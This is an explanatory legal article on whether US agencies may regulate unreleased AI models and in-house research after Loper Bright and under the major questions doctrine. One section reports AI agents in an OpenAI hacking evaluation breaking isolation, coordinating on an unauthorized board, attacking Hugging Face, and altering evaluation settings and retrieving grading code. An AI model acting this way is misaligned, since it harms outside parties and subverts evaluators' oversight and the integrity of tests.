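# Can US agencies regulate unreleased AI models and in-house AI research after Loper Bright?

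## Agency rules and AI models kept inside companies

A US federal agency can make binding rules for companies only if Congress has given it that power by statute. Administrative law, which governs what agencies may do and how courts check them, determines whether any agency has such power over artificial intelligence (AI) models that a company has not released and over the company's research with them. Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and use new models in-house before any customer sees them, and in 2026 models under internal testing caused damage to outsiders. Lawmakers and officials have since proposed controls that would apply before release. In recent years, the Supreme Court has given agencies less room to interpret old statutes broadly.

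### Where an agency's power comes from

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute, governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines an agency as any authority of the US government except Congress, the courts and a few others, such as the governments of the territories. This definition covers the Commerce Department and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards.

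Congress gives agencies power largely because they have technical expertise and can work out the details of a program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. Lawyers call this grant of power a delegation. A valid rule made under a delegation binds companies and courts as a statute would, though Congress can amend the delegation or repeal the rule. An agency has no authority to regulate without a delegation, and no agency has a general power to protect the public from new dangers.

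The Supreme Court applied that limit strictly in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022). OSHA had required employers with at least 100 employees to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested every week, a rule that covered about 84 million people. Its statute lets it set "occupational safety and health standards". The Court blocked the rule while the litigation went on, because the challengers were likely to win. It wrote that agencies are "creatures of statute" and that a virus people also catch at home and at sporting events is not an occupational hazard in most workplaces. It added that OSHA could regulate risks peculiar to certain jobs, such as the risk to researchers who work with the virus.

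That last remark gives little support for rules on in-house models. An AI company's staff are employees, but the dangers that worry lawmakers fall mostly on people outside the company, and a statute about employee safety does little to protect them.

### How an agency makes a rule, and what it can do instead

Agencies make most binding rules through a procedure called notice and comment. The agency first publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Under the rulemaking section of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, the notice must refer to the legal authority for the proposal, so the agency has to name its statute at the outset. Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must consider the comments, and it publishes the final rule with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The rule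 generally cannot take effect for another 30 days.

The White House also reviews significant rules, and the agency must show that the benefits of an economically significant rule justify its costs. A court may then strike down a rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, went beyond its statute, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service. Disputes over AI rules will mostly be about whether the agency went beyond its statute.

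An agency can skip notice and comment for military and foreign affairs functions, for guidance that only interprets the law or states policy, and where it finds good cause to think the procedure impracticable or against the public interest. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that the ordinary notice-and-comment timetable may be too slow for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

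An agency order decides a particular matter, such as whether to grant or revoke one company's license. In ordinary usage, an agency rule is general and binds every company that meets its terms, including companies that do not exist yet. But the APA's definition of a rule covers statements of "general or particular applicability", so a directive that names a single company could be a rule or an order. The best-known federal action against an AI developer so far applied only to Anthropic. In June 2026 the government placed export controls on two of the company's models, which forced their removal from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls this step unprecedented.

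Then there are voluntary arrangements, which bind nobody. The Trump administration has leaned on them heavily:

- In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials wanted to understand the security risks before the models reached the market.
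- In early August, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models and declined to publish it.
- In September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism to enforce it.

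The six companies added deadlines to the accord in December, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord therefore covers companies' in-house work, but a company can abandon its pledges without breaking the law.

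### What happens to a model before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators often identify such a model by the amount of computation used to train it. During training, a large cluster of chips processes enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. This can take months. Further rounds of training then teach the model to follow instructions, use software tools and work through long tasks.

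Testing overlaps with training. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, check what the model can do, including whether it can break into computer systems or help someone build a weapon. These tests can be risky because evaluators often have to give the model tools and a realistic environment to act in.

Employees may start using the model for their own work, such as writing code and analyzing data, long before customers have access. They may also use it for AI research, where it proposes experiments, writes and runs the training code, and reads the results, which are then used to develop the next model. Lawyers and policy writers call all of this internal use. A model is unreleased until its developer offers it to outside users. Developers don't have to release a model, and one might keep its best model in-house if it found the model more valuable for research than as a product.

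Most of the statutes that might apply cover events that happen after a product is developed. The drug laws require approval before a company sends a new drug into interstate commerce. The Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair business practices depends on injury to consumers. Export controls, in their basic form, cover goods, software or technical knowledge going to foreigners. A model that stays on its developer's own servers and is used only by staff has no buyers or consumers, and may not involve an export. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body most involved in AI testing, can write standards for the industry, but Mark and Scher point out that its statute gives it no authority to enforce them or penalize anyone.

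Congress can authorize agencies to regulate earlier stages of development. A company needs a federal permit to build a nuclear reactor as well as a license to run it, and the Food and Drug Administration oversees drug trials years before a drug goes on sale. Mark and Scher take both as templates for AI, but in each case the agency's authority to regulate early comes from statutes that Congress wrote for that industry.

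### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident that did the most to prompt the current proposals happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, reconstructed the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

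According to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *AI #195*, five AI agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

The model that harmed Hugging Face, a company other than its developer, had not been released to customers, so a rule that applied only from release would have come too late. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, and describes a class action over the break-in that relies on a California computer-crime statute. Supporters of rules want testing and containment checked before any damage occurs, whereas a lawsuit of this kind establishes blame afterward.

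Members of Congress responded within days. On July 23, they unveiled a bipartisan bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security would hold this power and could use it in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

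The episode shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, which is reason enough to examine the pre-release stage. It is not enough to establish how often such harm occurs or which rule would have prevented it in this case.

### Four sample rules

"Regulating in-house AI" could mean requiring companies to file a form or imposing a ban, and the law treats those very differently. Four sample rules make the question more specific. Suppose an agency, most plausibly the Commerce Department, issued each one after notice and comment.

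1. The reporting rule: every developer of a frontier model must file a quarterly report on its training runs and on its internal use of models.
2. The safeguard rule: a developer must test models that only its staff use, and must secure them against theft and against escape from its control, to standards the agency sets.
3. The license rule: a developer must obtain the agency's permission before its own staff may use a new frontier model.
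4. The research limit: a developer may let models carry out AI research only up to a set point, for instance only where a person approves each large experiment.

Each of these rules resembles a real policy or proposal. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, called for reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 computational operations. The closest matches for the other three rules are bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, under which government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment. The draft would also let the regulator require meaningful human oversight and limit the growth of capabilities, which Hashim reads as enough to ban fully automated AI research. Another bill, the MONITOR Act, would require a license before a model is released, whereas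 the license rule above would require one before staff first use it.

As of early December 2026, no federal statute expressly authorizes any of the four. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The SAFE and MONITOR bills and a third, the FRONTIER Act, were still only proposals on December 4. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

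The word "expressly" matters in that statement because an older statute with general wording might still cover one of the rules. The most likely candidate is the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply for national defense, which Biden's order invoked for its reporting requirements. The Hyperdimensional newsletter post *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* treats that use as unambiguously lawful. Mark and Scher are much more doubtful about extending the act to licensing or research secrecy, since Congress meant it to keep critical materials available. The two positions are compatible because a statute can let the government demand information without letting it forbid conduct.

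### The argument against such rules

The legal case against all four rules runs as follows.

1. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, and no longer accept an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable. (The Supreme Court settled this in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.)
2. Rules on unreleased models and in-house AI research raise a major question, one of vast economic or political significance, and on such questions an agency must show clear authorization from Congress.
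3. No existing statute clearly authorizes these rules.
4. Congress could pass a new statute, but a very broad one might hand over more power than the Constitution allows.
5. So the rules fail unless Congress writes a statute that is clear about the power it grants and sets limits on it.

Mark and Scher defend much of this, and their agreement carries some weight because they regard government approval of AI models as sound policy. They conclude that neither an approval scheme nor the classification of AI research is tenable under agencies' current powers. They have "no doubt" that approval rules raise a major question, and cite more than $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2024. But they were writing about approval for training and release, and about keeping research findings secret. Their reasoning extends easily to the license rule. A quarterly report, which leaves a developer free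 to train and use whatever it likes, is much less obviously a matter of vast significance. If it is not, the agency does not need clear authorization and only has to persuade a court that its reading of the statute is the best one. The argument could therefore succeed against the license rule and fail against the reporting rule.

The 2024 decision also does less on its own than its reputation suggests. *After Chevron*, a law-firm memorandum by Bamberger, Boccuzzi and colleagues from the summer of 2024, stresses that the decision affects only rules that rest on a statute's silence or ambiguity. Clear grants of power still stand. Congress could expressly authorize any of the four rules, and the remaining dispute would be over how much guidance it had to give the agency on using that power.

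Even a rule that a statute fully authorizes could be challenged under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the risk is greatest when the government tries to stop researchers from publishing.

The argument also does not cover informal pressure. Within days of the 2024 decision, Hyperdimensional warned that if formal rules become harder to defend, officials may instead email a company to say that they dislike a safety practice or would prefer a later release date. Only the company would have standing to sue, and its grounds for doing so are unclear.

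## How Loper Bright changed the reading of agency statutes

From 1984 to 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute as long as it was reasonable. This rule, called Chevron deference after the decision that introduced it, helped agencies apply old statutes to new problems. Its end matters for in-house AI because the older statutes an agency might rely on do not mention the subject, so the outcome of a lawsuit could depend on who gets to interpret them.

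### Chevron's two steps

*Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* concerned the Clean Air Act, which required a permit to build or modify a "stationary source" of air pollution. That phrase could mean each machine or a whole plant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that a whole plant could count as one source, so a company could replace a machine without that permit if the plant's total emissions did not rise. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) traces the policy to the Reagan administration's deregulatory agenda. Chevron deference could therefore help an agency loosen rules as well as tighten them.

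The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading and set out a test with two steps:

1. The court asked whether Congress had "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If so, the statute controlled and the agency's opinion made no difference.
2. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court asked only whether the agency's reading was permissible. It had to accept a permissible reading even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

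This also let agencies change their minds. A new administration could replace one reasonable reading with another and receive the same deference.

The Court later explained that the test rested on a presumption that Congress wants an agency to fill gaps in statutes that the agency administers. Over time, the Court added conditions: the agency generally had to have used notice and comment or a formal hearing, it had to be in charge of the statute, and the question could not be one of deep economic and political significance. The license rule, which would require a developer to get permission before its own staff used a new model, might have failed the last condition well before 2024.

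### What the Court held in 2024

Six U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to overrule *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Fishing companies had challenged a federal rule that made some of them pay for observers on their boats. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether that rule was lawful.

Chief Justice Roberts based the opinion on the APA. Section 706 requires a reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law" and to interpret statutory provisions. It also sets lenient standards for reviewing an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but none for questions of law. Roberts inferred that Congress had left legal questions to judges. Because the holding rests on a statute, Congress could in principle restore deference by amending the APA, although Justice Thomas wrote separately that Chevron also violated the Constitution.

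Roberts then rejected Chevron's presumption that Congress means to leave a question to the agency whenever a statute is ambiguous. A gap in a statute may be an accident, and Congress may never have thought about the question. In cases that involve no agency, judges routinely resolve ambiguities with the ordinary tools of interpretation, such as the meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions and the established canons, and they settle on one reading. Roberts held that they must do the same when an agency is a party. He wrote that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it, and that if an interpretation "is not the best, it is not permissible."

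Under Loper Bright, an old statute can still cover a new technology, because general words can apply to things nobody had imagined when the statute was written. But the agency has to persuade the judge that the statute's words cover the technology. Roberts was especially unwilling to defer to agencies on the scope of their own power, and a challenge to a rule on unreleased models would very likely raise that question.

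Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Section 706 sets no standard for reviewing an agency's interpretation and so leaves room for deference. She also doubted that many questions of interpretation have a best legal answer. She gave the example of whether a certain chemical polymer counts as a "protein" under the drug laws, which a government scientist can judge better than a court. She also asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?", and predicted that courts would now play a commanding role in answering.

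The majority left earlier Chevron decisions standing. A holding that upheld a particular agency action remains precedent, and a later court may not discard it merely because it relied on Chevron. Lower courts disagree about how far this protection reaches. In the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), Mulvey, lead counsel for the fishing companies in *Loper Bright*, lists among the open questions whether the protection covers only the specific rule or also the interpretation behind it, and whether it extends to appeals court decisions. However these questions are resolved, the protection will help AI rules little, since there is no body of Chevron-era decisions upholding them.

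### Where an agency still has latitude

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency a choice. The U.S. Supreme Court named three ways in which Congress does this:

- It can tell an agency to define a term. One labor statute exempts certain workers who provide companionship services "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary".
- It can empower an agency to make rules that "fill up the details" of a program.
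- It can use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The Clean Air Act, for example, directs the EPA to regulate power plants if it finds regulation "appropriate and necessary".

When a statute gives an agency discretion, the judge decides independently how far that discretion extends, then checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits. The discretion may cover only part of a program. Suppose a statute let an agency set "appropriate" tests for models offered to the public. The agency could choose the tests, but it could not rely on the word "appropriate" to test models that nobody outside the company can use.

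An agency's view carries some weight even when Congress has delegated nothing. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), a court may respect that view according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent with the agency's past positions it is. *Loper Bright* kept this principle and added that a view may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Judges also give particular weight to an interpretation that dates from the statute's enactment and has not changed since. The Commerce Department could offer knowledge of how models behave during testing, but it could not point to decades of consistent practice.

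Courts still review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices more leniently than its readings of statutes. If the department found that AI agents can break out of a test environment, and chose one containment standard over another for that reason, a court would ask whether the finding had support and the choice was reasonable, not whether the court would have chosen the same standard.

### How the Court has applied it since

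*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) shows that an agency can win without deference. The justices read the Gun Control Act of 1968 for themselves and upheld a rule that treats some kits of unassembled gun parts as firearms. They also considered how the government had applied the act in the past. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, they treated longstanding and consistent practice as evidence of what the statute meant, in line with canons much older than *Skidmore*. An agency with a new theory about AI could cite the case to argue that an old statute may cover a new product, but it would have no such history of practice to support its reading.

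*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) separated interpretation from discretion more explicitly. The case concerned a planned railroad in Utah and the environmental report that federal law requires before approval. The Court wrote that judges review an agency's interpretation of a statute "de novo", meaning that they decide the question afresh. Mulvey and Pepson stress that sentence because some commentators and courts had doubted that "independent judgment" required de novo review. The agency still won, because the statute required a "detailed" report and the justices left the agency considerable room to decide how much detail was enough.

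Two decisions in 2026 tested how much latitude Congress can give agencies. The first was *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, a unanimous ruling in March. Immigration officials had decided that a family's suffering did not amount to "persecution", and the family argued that *Loper Bright* required judges to decide that question afresh. The Court held that the immigration statute requires deferential review of the whole determination, including the application of the legal term to the facts. Dallas (2026), in *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute*, reports that Justice Jackson relied on an earlier precedent and on amendments in which Congress had codified its standard. The Court explained in a footnote, reproduced in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026), that *Loper Bright* does not apply where a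 statute mandates deferential review. Congress can therefore order courts to defer, but the justices did not settle what happens when a statute is silent and an agency applies a legal term to particular facts.

In *Rutherford v. United States* (May 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court said that even when Congress expressly lets an agency define a term, the definition must "land within the statutory goalposts, no matter how wide they might be". Federal judges may shorten a prison sentence for "extraordinary and compelling" reasons, and Congress told the Sentencing Commission to describe those reasons. The commission decided that judges could sometimes consider that a prisoner would get a far shorter sentence under current law. Daniel Rutherford, for example, had received a mandatory minimum of 32 years for gun offenses that would now bring 14. But Congress had chosen not to apply the shorter sentences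 to people already sentenced, and the Court held by six votes to three that the resulting disparity could not count as an extraordinary and compelling reason.

Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that the majority had taken over a job Congress gave to the commission. In her view, the Court should have asked only whether the commission acted reasonably, and should not have rejected a definition because it would have chosen another. The majority did not deny that the commission had discretion, but it found that this definition conflicted with a choice Congress had made. It did not work out the full meaning of "extraordinary and compelling", so an agency that relies on an express power to define a term cannot know in advance exactly where the limits of that power lie.

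### An example: is staff use "deployment"?

Suppose Congress lets the Secretary of Commerce set safety standards for AI models "deployed in commerce". The Secretary issues the safeguard rule, which requires developers to test and secure models that only their staff use, and declares that staff use counts as deployment. A developer sues. Several thousand of its employees use a new model to write code and run experiments, but nobody outside the company has access to it.

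Under Chevron, the developer would have argued at step one that Congress had settled the matter, because "deployed in commerce" implies offering the model to someone else. The Secretary would have replied that engineers deploy software when they put it to work, whoever uses it, and that a business using a model to build its products is using it in commerce. Because both readings are plausible, a judge would probably have found the phrase ambiguous, moved to step two and upheld the rule, unless the judge thought the question too significant for deference.

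Under Loper Bright, the arguments are the same, but the judge now has to choose between them. "Deployed" on its own may slightly favor the Secretary, since people in the industry commonly speak of internal as well as external deployment. The words "in commerce" help the developer. Judges try to give each part of a statute some effect, and on the Secretary's reading the phrase would exclude almost nothing, since nearly every frontier developer is a business. Judges have also generally read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce". The Secretary could answer that Congress often includes such words only to invoke its constitutional power over interstate commerce.

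Other provisions might decide the case. If the statute required developers to give safety information to customers, that would suggest Congress meant released products. If it listed theft of a model's weights among the dangers, that would help the Secretary, because weights can be stolen before release. If the court had only the phrase itself to interpret, the developer would have a somewhat better case and would probably win. The Secretary could cite the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that in-house models are dangerous, and the judge might find it informative, but it would not prove that Congress covered those models in this statute.

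The Secretary might do better with a narrower claim. If the developer had also given forty outside contractors access, the Secretary could find that this particular model was deployed, which would be applying a legal term to specific facts. In the 1940s the Supreme Court sometimes deferred to such determinations, for instance when a labor board decided that newsboys were "employees". *Loper Bright* described those cases as limited to questions closely tied to the facts and noted that the Court had never followed them consistently. Kagan's dissent objected that agencies often establish what a term means by applying it to one case after another, so the line between interpreting a term and applying it is hard to draw. *Urias-Orellana* left the general question open.

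Suppose the statute covers models "deployed, as the Secretary shall define". Congress has expressly given the Secretary power to define the word. The judge therefore asks whether including staff use falls within the range the statute allows and whether the Secretary gave good reasons for it, not whether it is the best reading of "deployed". Having thousands of employees use a finished model is within the word's ordinary range of meaning, so the Secretary should win unless something else in the statute weighs against that reading.

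*Rutherford* shows the limits this power would have. The Secretary could hardly define "deployed" to include a half-trained model that nobody has used. A definition that covered models used only for research would also fail if another section exempted them. If the statute authorized the Secretary only to set standards, the power to define "deployed" would not allow the Secretary to demand licenses. And if Congress kept the words "in commerce" but let the Secretary define only "deployed", the developer could still argue that use by its own staff is not in commerce, and the judge would decide that question independently.

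An agency with the power to define a term can also change the definition later. A new Secretary could remove staff use from the definition by going through notice and comment and adequately explaining the change, just as agencies could change their readings of statutes under Chevron.

### How often agencies win

Courts quickly began citing *Loper Bright*. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, counts more than 400 citations in the decision's first six months, while *Chevron* averaged about 450 a year over its lifetime. It is hard to tell from citation counts alone who won the cases.

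Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months that dealt with the new approach in substance. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57 percent, where a win means that the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if it struck down the rule for another reason. The study comes from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors regulation. The results varied a great deal with how the court resolved the case:

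| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision controlled | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had delegated discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading of an ambiguous term | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

For comparison, Goodwin and Holm cite a 2017 study by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, which found that agencies won 77.4 percent of cases under *Chevron* and 56 percent under *Skidmore*. Respect for the agency's view seems to have made little difference after 2024. Courts considered the *Skidmore* factors in 15 of the 49 cases in the fourth row, and agencies won eight of those, about the same share as in all 49.

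These numbers don't show that an agency can raise its chances from about even to nearly 90 percent by persuading a judge that Congress delegated discretion. A judge who finds a delegation has already accepted much of the agency's case, and a judge who calls a text unambiguous has often done so because the agency's reading conflicts with it. The groups of cases are also small, and the cases predate *Rutherford*, in which the Court found that an agency with delegated discretion had gone too far.

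Agencies' win rates are hard to compare with those from the Chevron years because the mix of cases may have changed. Agencies may now write more cautious rules, and companies may bring challenges they once thought hopeless. *Deference Realities* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 published federal decisions, warns that many obstacles make it hard to infer the effect of deference law from win rates, though it finds that careful study can overcome some of them. A fall of about 20 percentage points is consistent with a real loss of agency power but does not measure that loss precisely. A Justice Department attorney was more upbeat, saying in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, according to *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026).

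### How much has changed?

Desai, in *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, expects the practical effects to be small. Desai reads the decision mainly as a statement of principle, that courts have the last word on the law, and argues that judges can weigh the same considerations as before within a tidier structure. They can still find that Congress delegated discretion and give an agency's view respect. They also still know less than agencies about technical subjects and have limited time to master them. Desai cites several scholars who broadly agree, including Adrian Vermeule, who thinks courts can keep deferring in many of the same cases under a different legal label.

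Others expect a large change, including both supporters and critics of the decision. The law professor Erwin Chemerinsky predicted that courts would become much more likely to overturn health and safety rules. Mulvey and Pepson, who approve of the decision, read it as requiring judges to find the statute's original public meaning and to treat an agency's opinion only as evidence of that meaning. Replying to Goodwin and Holm, Mulvey argues that delegated discretion differs from Chevron deference because a judge must now find the delegation in the statute and determine its limits. But Mulvey concedes that a determined judge could bring deference back by finding delegations where there are none.

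*Rutherford* supports Mulvey's view of the limits, because the Court enforced them against an agency with an unusually explicit grant of authority. *Seven County* and *Urias-Orellana* fit Desai's account better, because in both cases the agency kept wide latitude that the justices traced to a statute.

Loper Bright weakens an agency's position most when the agency relies on an older, general statute to regulate in-house AI. The agency would usually have no power to define the crucial term and no settled practice to cite. Under Chevron, it could still have won with a reasonable reading. The loss of Chevron would matter much less if Congress passed a new AI statute that expressly left definitions to an agency.

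## The major questions doctrine after the 2026 tariff decision

The major questions doctrine requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorization from Congress. A plausible reading of a broadly worded statute is not enough. The justices disagree about where this rule comes from, how strict it is and whether it covers national security. All three disputes came up in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), in which the Supreme Court ended the tariffs that President Trump had imposed by declaring national emergencies.

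Under *Loper Bright*, courts decide what a statute means, and the major questions doctrine determines how clear the statute has to be. A judge who finds the agency's reading slightly better than the challenger's will normally uphold the rule, but that may not be enough if the question is major. If the Secretary of Commerce in the earlier example persuaded a judge that "deployed in commerce" probably covers staff use, the Secretary could still lose if the judge considered the question major.

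Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case, set out the conditions under which the doctrine makes a difference:

1. The executive branch relies on a generally worded statute to exercise a specific power of major economic and political significance.
2. The statute does not mention that power.
3. The statute's general words nevertheless cover it, so a court would uphold the action in an ordinary case.

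If the words do not cover the power at all, the government loses without any help from the doctrine.

Justice Gorsuch argued in the tariff case that the major questions doctrine and Chevron deference often applied to the same disputes and gave opposite results, so the end of Chevron removed that conflict.

### How the Court recognizes a major question

Five earlier decisions show what the Court looks for.

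| Case | Words of the statute | Power claimed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | "Drugs", including articles intended to affect the body's functions | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate tobacco products | Rejected |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Regulations "necessary" to prevent the spread of communicable diseases | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would halt evictions across the country during the pandemic | Rejected |
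| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | Standards for safe and healthful working conditions | OSHA would require vaccination or testing for 84 million people | Blocked during the litigation |
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | The "best system of emission reduction" for power plants | The EPA would force a national shift away from coal | Rejected |
| *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) | Power to "waive or modify" student-aid provisions in an emergency | The Secretary of Education would cancel $430 billion in student debt | Rejected |

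In each case the agency had a respectable argument from the text, since nicotine does affect the body and a ban on evictions could slow the spread of a virus. The Court looked beyond the definitions because the agencies claimed such large powers. The eviction ban, for example, involved nearly $50 billion.

A rule's size alone does not put it outside an agency's authority. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court upheld a vaccination requirement for millions of health-care workers under a statute that let the health department set safety conditions for medical facilities. The statute did not mention vaccines, but the department regularly required safety precautions of health-care workers, and states commonly required those workers to be vaccinated.

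Kavanaugh drew four considerations from the cases for judging whether a general statute authorizes a major power clearly enough:

- **Novelty.** The Court distrusts an agency that finds a new power in an old statute. OSHA had existed for half a century without issuing a broad public health rule like the vaccine mandate.
- **The agency's past position.** The FDA had repeatedly said that it had no authority over tobacco. (Congress later granted that authority by statute.)
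- **Expertise.** The CDC knows about disease, but it was regulating landlords and tenants.
- **The place and wording of the provision.** The EPA relied on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass legislation that would have authorized a similar program.

Gorsuch uses much the same list but warns against treating it as a checklist. An agency can act clearly within its expertise and still lose because for decades nobody had found that power in the statute. The considerations also overlap with the test for whether a question is major. Novelty, for instance, can make a court both suspect that a power is extraordinary and doubt that Congress granted it.

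### What six justices agreed on

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency. The President may then, among other things, "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then put a 25 percent tariff on most Canadian and Mexican imports and a tariff of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The tariffs raised more than $200 billion, according to law professor Ronald Levin's essay *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* in The Regulatory Review.

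On February 20, 2026, six justices held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson. Their shared reasoning concerned the statute's words:

- IEEPA contains a long list of powers, and none of them mentions tariffs or duties. Congress uses such words when it delegates the power to impose tariffs.
- The power to regulate something does not ordinarily include the power to tax it. The government conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate securities trading but may not tax it.
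- The same phrase in IEEPA covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. If "regulate" included taxing, part of the statute would be unconstitutional.
- No earlier President had used IEEPA to impose a tariff.

The six justices did not define everything that "regulate importation" covers. They decided only that it does not cover tariffs.

Lim (2026) observes in *What Makes a Question "Major"?* that the Court's main analysis rested on IEEPA's text and structure, although the major questions doctrine was a key point of disagreement. Levin goes further and finds no sign in Roberts's opinion that Roberts would have decided any issue differently without the doctrine. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much the doctrine changes outcomes.

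### Where the six divided

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the passages in which Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine. Roberts argued that Congress would not have handed over its power to tax in vague language. When Congress lets Presidents impose tariffs, it sets limits, such as a maximum of 15 percent for 150 days, whereas Trump claimed a power without limits on amount, duration or scope. To stress the size of the program, the government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut deficits by $4 trillion and support international agreements worth $15 trillion. Roberts used those figures against the government, since they were far larger than the $430 billion at stake in the student-loan case.

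In the tariff decision, Chief Justice Roberts did not say whether the major questions doctrine enforces the Constitution or only helps judges work out what Congress meant. *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, published by the California Law Review, argues that he held three votes together by avoiding a clear answer and citing context, common sense and constitutional structure. Justices Gorsuch and Barrett each wrote a separate opinion that gave a clear answer.

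Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a clear-statement rule. Because the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, officials who claim an extraordinary share of it must point to specific authority, even if a statute's general words would ordinarily be broad enough. He traces the idea to old rules about agents and corporations. In a 1786 English case, a cutlers' company had seized a member's badly made forks. Parliament had given the company broad power to make bylaws, but the court held the seizure unlawful because Parliament had not expressly granted a power of forfeiture.

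Gorsuch also made a practical argument that if a court mistakenly reads a large power into a statute, Congress may never get it back, since a President can veto a repeal. He denied that Congress had to use particular words. "Tax on imported goods" would have worked as well as "tariff", but "regulate" could describe almost anything a government does.

Barrett thinks such a rule can turn judges into policymakers. If the Constitution permits Congress to grant a power, she asked, "who are we to get in the way?" In her view, the doctrine is part of the ordinary reading of a statute in context. A reasonable reader knows that the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and so expects Congress to make the largest policy decisions itself. That expectation affects the most natural meaning of the statute's words, but a judge cannot use it to reject that meaning.

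Barrett's best-known illustration comes from the student-loan case. A parent gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The children have fun, but most people would say the trip went beyond the instruction. Gorsuch replied that this intuition depends on a rule about delegated authority, because nobody would object if the other parent took the children on the same trip. For Barrett, context can still make the babysitter's authority clear enough, for example if the parent had left tickets to the park on the kitchen counter.

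Barrett suggested that she and Gorsuch might differ only over how much clarity to require. That difference could decide a case where an agency has a broad statute and a long record of using it in similar ways. Barrett would count the record in the agency's favor, while Gorsuch would be more likely to insist on specific language.

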